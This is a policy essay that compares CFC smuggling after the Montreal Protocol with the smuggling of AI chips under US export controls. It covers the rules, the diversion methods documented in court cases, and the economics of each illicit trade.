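# What CFC smuggling can teach about enforcing export controls on AI chips

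## What is being controlled in each case, and why compare them?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foams. They damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to cut their production. AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China and some other countries. Both sets of rules led to smuggling. The illegal trade in CFCs began in the mid-1990s, so there is a long record of how governments tried to stop it and how well their efforts worked, which may offer lessons for chips. No study seems to have compared the two trades in detail. Any lessons for chips are therefore inferences, and their value depends on how similar the two systems of control are.

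### The phase-out of CFCs

CFCs made excellent refrigerants because they do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. In 1974 the chemists Frank Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that this stability lets CFCs survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. They proposed that the chlorine would destroy large amounts of ozone. In 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements of abnormally low ozone over Antarctica. According to *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection*, a brochure from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when the world was making more than 1.8 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances a year. Every UN member has since joined. The first controls covered five CFCs and three halons, gases used to put out fires.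 One of the five CFCs, CFC-12 (also sold as R-12), was used in car air conditioners and later became the smugglers' main product.

The treaty sets limits on each country's production and on its consumption. Nobody could meter the gas in every refrigerator, so the drafters defined consumption by arithmetic. Article 1, in the text that UNEP publishes, gives the formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

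A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 30 and exports 50 counts as having consumed 80, however much its refrigerators and spray cans used that year. Production excludes recycled gas and any gas that a country destroys by an approved method or uses up as raw material for other chemicals. Gas inside a finished product, such as a refrigerator, does not count as a controlled substance.

Under this way of counting, a tonne of CFCs shipped abroad added to the importing country's consumption and reduced the exporting country's, so the importer had the more pressing reason to watch its border. The national totals also depended on accurate customs records. A smuggled tonne was never counted, and a tonne that a trader falsely declared as re-exported was subtracted from the total even though it stayed in the country.

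The limits on CFCs tightened quickly. The original protocol required only a 50 per cent cut in production. According to NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, the parties agreed in London in 1990 to end production and consumption of the most damaging substances by 2000 in developed nations and by 2010 in developing ones, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed nations forward to 1996. The European Union stopped most production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996. Both allowed exceptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, and for "basic domestic needs", meaning supply to developing countries that could still lawfully buy CFCs. Developing-country parties, covered by Article 5 of the treaty, had a slower schedule, with a freeze at their average 1995–97 level, cuts of 50 per cent by 2005 and 85 per cent by 2007, and a complete phase-out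 in 2010.

For about fourteen years, a factory in China could lawfully make a gas that a factory in Ohio could not. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) accepts that rich countries should have moved first, but argues that the staggered schedule created the conditions for an illegal trade that nobody had foreseen in 1987. The report is by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that has investigated refrigerant smugglers undercover since the 1990s. Chinese CFC output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996, just as legal supply in the West was running out and millions of Western cars and refrigerators still needed the gas. The schedule was not the only cause. According to the report, most of the first wave of contraband came from Russia, an industrialised country whose plants were still producing, and China became the main source later.

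### The denial of AI chips

An AI chip performs a huge number of simple calculations at once. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings as the model works through its training data, and developers spread that work across thousands of chips wired together in a data centre. Running the finished model for users takes additional chips. Developers with more computing power have generally been able to build more capable models. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher for the Washington think tank CSIS, sums up the assumption behind the first US rules as an equation in which performance equals quality (how fast each chip is) times quantity (how many chips a developer can connect). Memory also matters, because a fast processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly.

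The US government's concern about AI chips is partly military. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cites worries that chips with AI applications could help malicious actors and strengthen the advanced computing and armed forces of US adversaries. In September 2022, then national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

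The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls, usually by requiring licences. A company that wants to send a listed item to a listed destination must apply for a licence, and BIS and other agencies decide. Their decision depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits.

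A licence requirement still applies after the goods leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a re-export as the shipment of an item subject to its regulations from one foreign country to another. If a Malaysian firm lawfully buys a server full of AI chips and later sells it to a customer in Shanghai, the firm needs a US licence for the second sale, although neither party is American. The foreign direct product rule also extends US law to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without such a rule, the controls would be easy to avoid, because the leading AI chips are made in Taiwan.

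BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It covered chips that exceeded two thresholds. The first applied to a score now called total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The second applied to the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the dominant designer, promptly released versions of its best chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with connection speeds reduced to 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and lowered the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 for chips with enough performance per unit of area. According to CSIS, it also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries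 to stop diversion through them.

The 2023 revision also based licensing on ownership. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company's data centre is elsewhere. Exporters were evidently unsure whether this still applied after later changes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have imposed licensing on chip sales worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it.

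In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into law on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a range that takes in the H200 and AMD's MI325X, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The applicant has to meet several conditions:

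- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. A firm that had sold a million of the chips at home could send 500,000.
- Chinese orders may not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American buyers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are what the application describes.
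- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips over the internet, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. Re-exports to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on its way to China. Chips of this class that are not staying in the US supply chain now face a 25 per cent US import tariff, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The law firm reads the tariff as a way of carrying out the president's promise that a quarter of the proceeds would go to the United States.

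Sales did not begin as soon as the US permitted them. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By the end of May BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), which cites House committee records that mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing was admitting the chips in limited numbers, with most of each buyer's US allowance to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but in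 November its interim chief executive said that shipments had stopped, without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which reports this, adds that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because they lacked Chinese approval.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes four main changes, none of which withdraws the January policy on the H200. BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It restored licence requirements for the countries on its standing lists of concern and, citing the risk of diversion, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for buyers that have a US parent. It tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers. It also addressed rented access to chips for the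 first time.

Until then, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips remotely that it could not lawfully buy. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over a network is not an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The stated aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to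 American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The ozone treaty never faced this difficulty, because CFCs have to be physically present where they are used.

Rules on renting go somewhat beyond export control in the ordinary sense. They belong to what specialists call compute governance, which uses chips, data centres and cloud services to influence who can develop AI and on what terms. Compute governance includes export control, duties on cloud companies to identify their customers, government reporting for very large training runs, and technical means of checking where a chip is. Computing power appeals to regulators because it comes in physical objects, which are harder to copy than software or data.

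### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

The markets for smuggled CFCs and smuggled AI chips have the same basic structure. Both goods are ordinary industrial products that, unlike heroin, are made legally and in quantity. Buyers behind a legal barrier want them badly, mostly for commonplace purposes such as refilling an air conditioner at a garage or training a model at an internet company. A smuggler does not need a secret factory, only a way to buy openly on one side of the barrier and misdescribe the goods, the buyer or the destination on the way to the other. The ozone-era tools were meant to deal with diversion from a lawful trade, so they are at least worth considering for chips.

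But the treaty aimed to phase out CFCs everywhere. A kilogram of CFC-12 does the same harm to the ozone layer whether it escapes in Florida or Bihar, so enforcement officers didn't need to know who the final user was. With AI chips, the United States wants its companies to make and sell more each year, but objects to some of the buyers. It may welcome the export of an H200 to one data centre and prohibit the export of the same chip to another, so officials need to know who owns the data centre and who is using the chips.

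The difference also affects how long enforcement has to last. The legal supply of CFCs shrank on a published timetable, and China agreed to close its plants by 2007, three years early, in return for money from the treaty's fund. Demand also fell as old refrigerators were scrapped. CFC smugglers were therefore working in a shrinking market, whereas the market for chips is growing and more of them are available for diversion every year. The contrast is weaker if refrigerants are considered as a group, because the gases that replaced CFCs, first HCFCs and then HFCs, were later restricted too, and the illegal trade moved on to them. Any one model of chip also becomes less important as better ones appear, so a barrier may only have to hold for a few years for each generation. The easing of controls on the H200 fits that pattern, though politics and lobbying also played a large part.

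The two sets of controls also apply at opposite ends of the route. In the 1990s, CFC controls worked mainly at the point of entry, where American and European customs officers kept out a gas that their own governments had banned. The treaty did not oblige its members to license exports as well as imports until after a 1997 amendment. US chip rules work at the point of exit, and beyond the first foreign port they depend on paperwork and the cooperation of other governments. China now decides case by case which H200s to let in, so these chips face a check at both ends, but China's aim is to reduce its dependence on American technology, not to enforce US law.

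## How do the two trades get past the controls?

Smugglers of CFCs and smugglers of AI chips tell much the same lies to different people. Someone bringing CFC-12 into Florida in 1995 had to get it past customs in the US, the country trying to keep it out. Someone sending chips to China has to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, who check that a customer may lawfully buy, and then the US authorities. In both trades a smuggler may lie about where the goods are going, what they are, or the origin or owner that determines their legal status. If an inspector comes, the smuggler also needs something to show. Most schemes combine several of these deceptions.

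The evidence is firmer for CFCs than for chips. Courts decided the main CFC cases years ago, and traders explained their methods to undercover staff of the Environmental Investigation Agency posing as customers. The traders may have exaggerated to make a sale, but customs officers later seized shipments disguised in the ways they described. Much of the evidence on chips comes from indictments, which set out what prosecutors intend to prove. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December 2026, counts 14 defendants in five federal cases. Some defendants have pleaded guilty and courts have issued judgments, but one court excluded key evidence.

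### False destinations

A country's customs service usually does not treat goods that are only passing through as ordinary imports, and early CFC smugglers relied on this. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the Russian gas that made up most of the first wave reached the United States through brokers in Europe. The shipping papers usually said it was in transit to Latin America or the Caribbean, where countries could still buy CFCs legally, but it ended up on the American market. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes and filed false manifests stating that it had re-exported the gas, so on paper the gas added nothing to American consumption. The firm's manager went to prison.

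Some of the Russian gas stopped in Britain on the way. A European customs scheme called Inward Processing Relief let companies bring in CFCs for repackaging. Under this scheme, the gas was officially bound for Latin America and the Caribbean, but traders diverted it to American buyers. Smugglers were still abusing transit papers 25 years later. In a 2022 Spanish case, a consignment of HFCs was, according to its documents, passing through the port of Valencia to Jordan, but the gas went on sale in Spain.

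Chip smugglers usually do send the goods to the declared destination, but they falsely claim that the goods will stay there. The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the allegations. Liaw and Chang had executives of a company in South-East Asia order servers as if for their own use. The manufacturer shipped the servers, often assembled in the United States, to its site in Taiwan and then to the customer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Each leg up to the customer's warehouse was an ordinary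 delivery to a company that really had bought the servers.

The South-East Asian company spent $2.5 billion on the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports generally describe the case as a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, but the Justice Department does not say that all of the servers reached China. It gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there.

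Other cases involve similar methods. Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to get servers to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that Lui's firm allegedly sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore under documents that named acceptable customers. Between January and October 2024, the firm received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Shipping companies are unlikely buyers of AI servers, so the payments alone might have raised questions. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130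 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found smaller flows in trade records. Its report *Covert Compute* identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, which is close to the price of a single server in one of the purchases alleged against Lui. The group could count only shipments whose records mentioned the chips by name, so it would have missed any whose descriptions smugglers had also falsified.

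When smugglers send goods through a third country, the exporter's papers may be in order at departure. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments left for Malaysia or Singapore with paperwork that appeared valid because, according to prosecutors, neither destination required a licence at the time. BIS closed that gap in November 2026 by requiring licences for both countries, though smugglers may move to others. The Florida fraud, by contrast, depended on gas that stayed in the United States. An officer who doubted the manifest could have looked for the gas in a local warehouse, but the crucial shipment of diverted chips leaves from a foreign port.

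### False labels

CFC smugglers could pass off CFCs as legal substitutes because they looked the same. HCFC-22 (sold as R-22) and HFC-134a (sold as R-134a) are colourless gases that came in the same sort of cylinder as CFC-12, so a customs officer could not tell them apart by eye. Importers were also buying both substitutes in quantity, so a container of either was not unusual.

In 1998 a trading company in the Chinese city of Ningbo offered Environmental Investigation Agency staff a container of CFC-12 under the name HCFC-22. It claimed to have been shipping CFCs to the European Union since 1995, including about six containers a year for one Italian buyer. Another local firm, Ningbo Sino-Resource, said that many of its customers asked for the same false name. By 2005, when the investigators returned, China was closing its CFC plants and had introduced licences. Sino-Resource, which had changed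 its name and used up its export licence, now offered to send CFC-12 in R-134a packaging. Its sales manager said the company had used this method many times.

Mislabelling became the main way of getting CFCs into Europe in the late 1990s. Customs statistics hinted at this, because they showed HCFC imports from China to Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands rising while European factories were still making HCFCs. Such a rise could have innocent causes, and only testing the contents could show whether a shipment was mislabelled. Sometimes the buyer was deceived too, as when smugglers sold CFC-12 as R-134a because R-134a fetched a higher price. In 2003 the Philippine authorities intercepted 15 tonnes of CFC-12 labelled as R-134a, and in 2005 Thai customs officers seized 200 cylinders labelled R-134a that held a mixture of CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs.

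The closest parallel in the chip trade is Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Court documents say that between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and the recipients, and Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Across the whole investigation, the authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

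The detail that attracted the most attention, an invented brand name, is still an allegation. According to the complaint against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, his associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who buy on someone else's behalf while claiming to be the customer. These buyers indicated that the chips were for use in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones that read SANDKYAN, the name of a company that does not exist, and the export papers described the contents as generic computer parts. Prosecutors have also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled goods for a logistics firm in Hong Kong and agreed to tell them not to mention China.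 Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

The inspections suggest that relabelling creates a problem for smugglers, because once the original marks are gone, the buyer presumably wants someone to confirm that the boxes hold genuine chips. Otherwise, a false label is easier to use on chips than on gas. A cylinder marked R-22 had to look like a product that customs officers saw regularly, whereas "computer parts" covers such a vast range of goods that the SANDKYAN boxes did not have to look like anything in particular. The name was also needed only until the boxes reached the buyer.

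The law also changed during the case. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that on the day of the DOJ's announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Hsu's pleas still stand, since he had no licence. But officers enforcing the CFC ban never had to explain why a product they were seizing would soon be legal.

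### False histories and false customers

A smuggler can also describe the goods correctly but lie about the facts that decide whether the sale is legal. For CFCs, the most useful lie was that new gas was recycled. For years the Montreal Protocol did not restrict trade in recycled gas. Recycled CFC-12 is the same chemical as new CFC-12, so anyone who could supply a plausible history for new gas could make its sale appear legal.

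Officials did not always question these histories. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a company based in Britain to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency calls the quantity unrealistic, because Russian plants were still making new CFCs and nobody there had a reason to collect the used gas. Other brokers set up in the Estonian port of Tallinn to be near the supply.

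The case of Taifun, a German company, exposed the method in Europe. Over three years, Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China, most of it apparently from a single trading company, and sold them at a large mark-up. In the shipping documents, it declared the chemicals as R-227, a legal replacement, although no factory in China was making R-227 at the time. It told its customers that they were buying recycled material from German military stockpiles.

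A buyer in Belgium noticed that the cylinders in one consignment had Chinese markings, which did not fit the gas's supposed origin in a German military store. Tests then found no impurities. Gas picks up contaminants over years in a refrigerator or fire-fighting system, so a completely pure sample was unlikely to be recycled. The buyer told the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes from China at the port of Rotterdam. The director was convicted in 2001, in the first case of trafficking in ozone-depleting substances to reach a court in the European Union.

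Customs might have stopped the shipments earlier by asking who in China made R-227, but the tip came from a customer whom Taifun had deceived. Suppliers also knew that high purity could show that a gas was not recycled. When investigators posing as buyers approached Chinese traders in 1997, Taifun's main supplier offered them fake recycling certificates, and the head of Ningbo Sino-Resource said that some clients "ask us to reduce purity and make R12 like recycled". Smugglers in South Africa pumped new CFCs into industrial refrigeration equipment used in mining, removed them soon afterwards and sold them to the United States as recycled. American officials stopped licensing these imports when they learned of the practice.

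A new chip has no history to falsify, but its legal status depends on the customer and the customer's ultimate parent. The key document is therefore the end-user statement, in which a buyer declares who will use the chips and for what. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men whom prosecutors accused in March 2026 of faking these statements and inventing buyers in Thailand. One, Matthew Kelly, allegedly drafted a message seeking companies to act as fronts, and his partner Stanley Yi Zheng told him to remove every reference to China. In October 2023 the group allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence. Another company's compliance controls stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

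Another front company seems to have had more success. Prosecutors allege that two men set up Janford Realtor, a property business in Tampa, Florida, to buy chips for China. The firm never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China through the scheme between October 2024 and January 2025, Gerut reports. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and one involving 50 H200s.

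The final buyers in China have less need to pretend, and some of their purchases even appear in official records. C4ADS used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes that bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars, with suppliers that lacked the usual credentials. The quantities are small, but C4ADS believes they understate the trade, because its search covered only six months of records and only those that named the chips. A university probably knows what it is buying and is glad to have it, so it has no reason to act as the Belgian company did.

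In the chip trade, the people best placed to notice something wrong are usually on the seller's side, like the compliance staff who stopped the order for 750 servers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the companies that build servers are not legally responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert them. But they may not avoid finding out, and they must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs. Nvidia sells partly through a few large distributors, which pass chips to many small resellers around the world. Each further sale puts the chips another step away from the company with the most to lose. A foreign reseller who breaks the rules is also liable under US law, but investigators may be unable to get its records without its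 government's help.

After Gatekeeper, Arnold & Porter advised companies to consider asking for end-user certificates even from buyers in the United States. Asking for them would have forced the straw purchasers in that case to lie in writing, but it would not have stopped anyone willing to forge a certificate. The alleged Thai scheme relied on forged certificates.

### Staged inspections

If an officer decides to open the container, false paperwork may not be enough. CFC smugglers prepared for this with double layering, which meant putting legal goods where the officer would look first. In 2003 the Philippine authorities seized 31 tonnes of CFCs in two shipping containers declared as holding R-22. The smugglers had placed a layer of genuine R-22 cylinders just inside the doors. That year a broker in Singapore offered the same arrangement to Environmental Investigation Agency investigators,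 and proposed to shrink-wrap the front layer to discourage officers from disturbing it. Smugglers also used double layering for the gases that replaced CFCs. The Kroy Corporation, which an American court found guilty in 2010 of illegally importing 418 tonnes of HCFC-22, combined it with false declarations.

The trick works because inspectors at a busy port rarely have time to unload a whole container. It also has to work only once, because the smuggler can sell the gas after the container leaves the port, and nobody will count the cylinders a year later.

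Chip buyers do face inspections after delivery, because US rules still apply to the goods. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly had thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas that stood in for machines already sent to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. EconoTimes reports that the manufacturer's own compliance team checked in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. According to the indictment, one of the auditors was away, staying with a buyer in South-East Asia.

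Some of the same dummies were used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department carried out its own inspection. Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker unpacked them at a rented warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back into the manufacturer's boxes. A surveillance camera filmed the two brokers. During the visit, Sun allegedly answered questions while pretending to be an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

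AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His agreement with prosecutors requires him to testify if they ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but a court has yet to decide what Liaw and Chang did.

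If the charges are true, one of the manufacturer's founders was helping to run the scheme that its auditors were checking on. Traders in the later HFC business also had inside help, and told investigators that they routinely bribed border officials. But CFC smugglers needed help from someone at the border, whereas in the chip case the insider was allegedly a board member of the company that made the goods.

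The two inspections also relied on things that are easy to copy. A serial-number sticker can go on any box, and a row of replicas looks much like a row of servers. Based on the case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors learn the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, look for signs of tampering on the labels and check that the equipment works. A dummy server would fail that last check. Video inspections would be cheaper, but they are easier to stage, and AI could generate a false feed, according to the paper.

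### What has no counterpart in the CFC trade

CFC smugglers always had to move the gas to the buyer, but a prohibited buyer can acquire AI chips without moving them from their declared location. Suppose a company in Singapore buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia and conceals that its ultimate parent is Chinese. An inspector will find the chips running at the declared site, but the sale needed a licence that nobody sought. C4ADS treats hidden ownership as a separate way around the controls, with Megaspeed, a large Singapore-based importer, as its example. In an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, prosecutors also alleged physical diversion in connection with Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026).

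Renting goes further, because the user does not need to own the chips. A developer in Shanghai can open an account with a data centre abroad, send its program and training data over the internet, and download the finished model. The operator may have bought the chips lawfully, so nobody has to forge a destination or remove a label. The export rules did not cover this until recently, and as late as August 2026 Avellar and Grunewald were still discussing the regulation of cloud access as a possibility.

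The November 2026 rule restricts chip rentals, but an ordinary Chinese company can still legally rent chips from a data centre that stays below the licensing threshold of roughly 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Some rentals from larger data centres can also continue for now, because centres already above the threshold have until February to get a licence.

The new rule gives Chinese customers and their suppliers a reason to use some of the older deceptions. A tenant could hide its parent behind a front company, as chip buyers already do, and customers may spread their work over several data centres to stay under a limit that applies to each one. Customs officers would find no evidence of either. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. They list this among the methods not yet used for export controls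 and rate its likely effectiveness as medium.

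## How do the smugglers' profits compare?

Smugglers pay for forged certificates, front companies and dummy servers out of the difference in price between the two sides of the barrier. Two measures are useful for comparing their profits. Value density, the price of a good per kilogram, determines how much cargo a smuggler must move to earn a given sum. The break-even seizure rate, which depends mainly on the mark-up, is the share of shipments a smuggler can lose before the trade becomes unprofitable. AI chips have always been worth far more per kilogram than CFCs. Their mark-up was much smaller than that on CFCs until 2026, when it rose so fast that the two mark-ups now look similar.

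### Value per kilogram

In the 1990s Taifun, the German importer, could buy CFC-12 in China for $2 a kilogram and sell it in the European Union for $35, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. At those prices, a container with 18 tonnes of gas would have cost $36,000 and sold for $630,000. Eighteen tonnes is slightly high for gas in small cylinders. Four containers that Malaysian customs seized in 2000 held 4,600 cylinders in total, or about 16 tonnes of gas per container if the cylinders were the usual 13.6-kilogram size.

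American wholesale prices were similar. Sheff reported in *The Chilling Effect*, a magazine article written soon after the US ban, that garages paid about $400 for a smuggled 30-pound canister, or $29 a kilogram. They then charged drivers as much as $80 a pound, and at that price they kept most of the money. A smuggler in the Mexican border town of Matamoros, who bought small cans for a dollar each, said he had taken in $30,000 in six runs.

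The October 2023 order in the alleged Thai scheme was for 750 AI servers at about $170 million, or $227,000 each. Prosecutors have not named the model, so its weight can only be guessed from similar machines. Nvidia (2024) lists its own server with eight H100 chips at 130 kilograms, or 170 with packaging, and Lenovo lists a comparable machine at about 103. Weights in that range would put the price at between $1,300 and $2,200 a kilogram, roughly 40 to 60 times what Taifun charged for its gas.

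The figures for newer machines are higher. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips weighs 208 kilograms in its crate, according to Nvidia, and costs about $550,000 in the United States, or about $2,600 a kilogram. In November 2026, vendors in Shenzhen, China, were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for one, or more than $14,000 a kilogram. Adjusting the CFC prices for inflation would roughly halve these ratios, but the difference would still be very large.

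At the Shenzhen price, a single server is worth about as much as five containers of CFC-12. According to Sheff, the Florida shipping company brought in some 4,000 tons of the gas over 15 months, with a street value of $52 million. About 16 B300 servers would sell for the same amount today, and they would weigh less than three and a half tonnes with their crates.

This makes random cargo searches much less useful. They were already difficult with CFCs, as a border inspector told Sheff that it was impossible to check every truck, and drug-sniffing dogs could not smell the gas. But CFC smugglers had to get large quantities past inspectors to make a fortune, while a B300 crate takes up less than a cubic metre and can travel by air or among other freight. Small consignments seem to be common, since those that C4ADS traced were worth about as much as one server on average. Customs officers would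 have to open far more boxes to find goods of a given value. Still, one successful search can take half a million dollars' worth of equipment off the market, so it makes sense to spend heavily on following up a good tip.

High value density also means that deception costs little relative to the value of the goods. A CFC smuggler who spent $500,000 on disguising one container would have lost most of the profit. Spending the same amount to disguise an order of several hundred AI servers would barely reduce the profit.

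### How many shipments a smuggler can lose

Suppose a smuggler buys a shipment for B, spends C on transport, bribes and disguise, and sells it for S. Officers seize a fraction p of all shipments, and each seizure also brings a fine F. The average profit per shipment is then:

(1 − p)S − B − C − pF

The trade pays as long as this is more than zero, which means that:

p < (S − B − C) / (S + F)

Without C and F, the right-hand side is 1 − B/S. It depends on the ratio between the two prices, so a smuggler can break even at a higher seizure rate with a cheap gas and a large mark-up than with an expensive chip and a small one. For Taifun's CFC-12 it is 33/35, or 94 per cent, so the company could have lost 16 of every 17 containers and still covered the cost of the gas. A chip sold at a 50 per cent mark-up has a break-even rate of only 33 per cent, and each seizure cancels the profit from two deliveries.

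Taifun's route was unusually lucrative. In another case, the Environmental Investigation Agency reports, smugglers sold CFC-12 as HFC-134a, which cost $90 a cylinder when CFC-12 cost $40, so they could lose 56 per cent of their gas and still break even. On the border between Nepal and India, the profit came from the difference in import tax, which was 5 per cent in Nepal and 54 per cent in India. Even if Indian prices rose by the full amount of the tax, smugglers there could lose only about 32 per cent of their gas before losing money. They still took an estimated 880 tonnes across the border between early 1999 and mid-2000, often by handcart. A low break-even rate does little to deter smuggling if officers seize an even smaller share of shipments.

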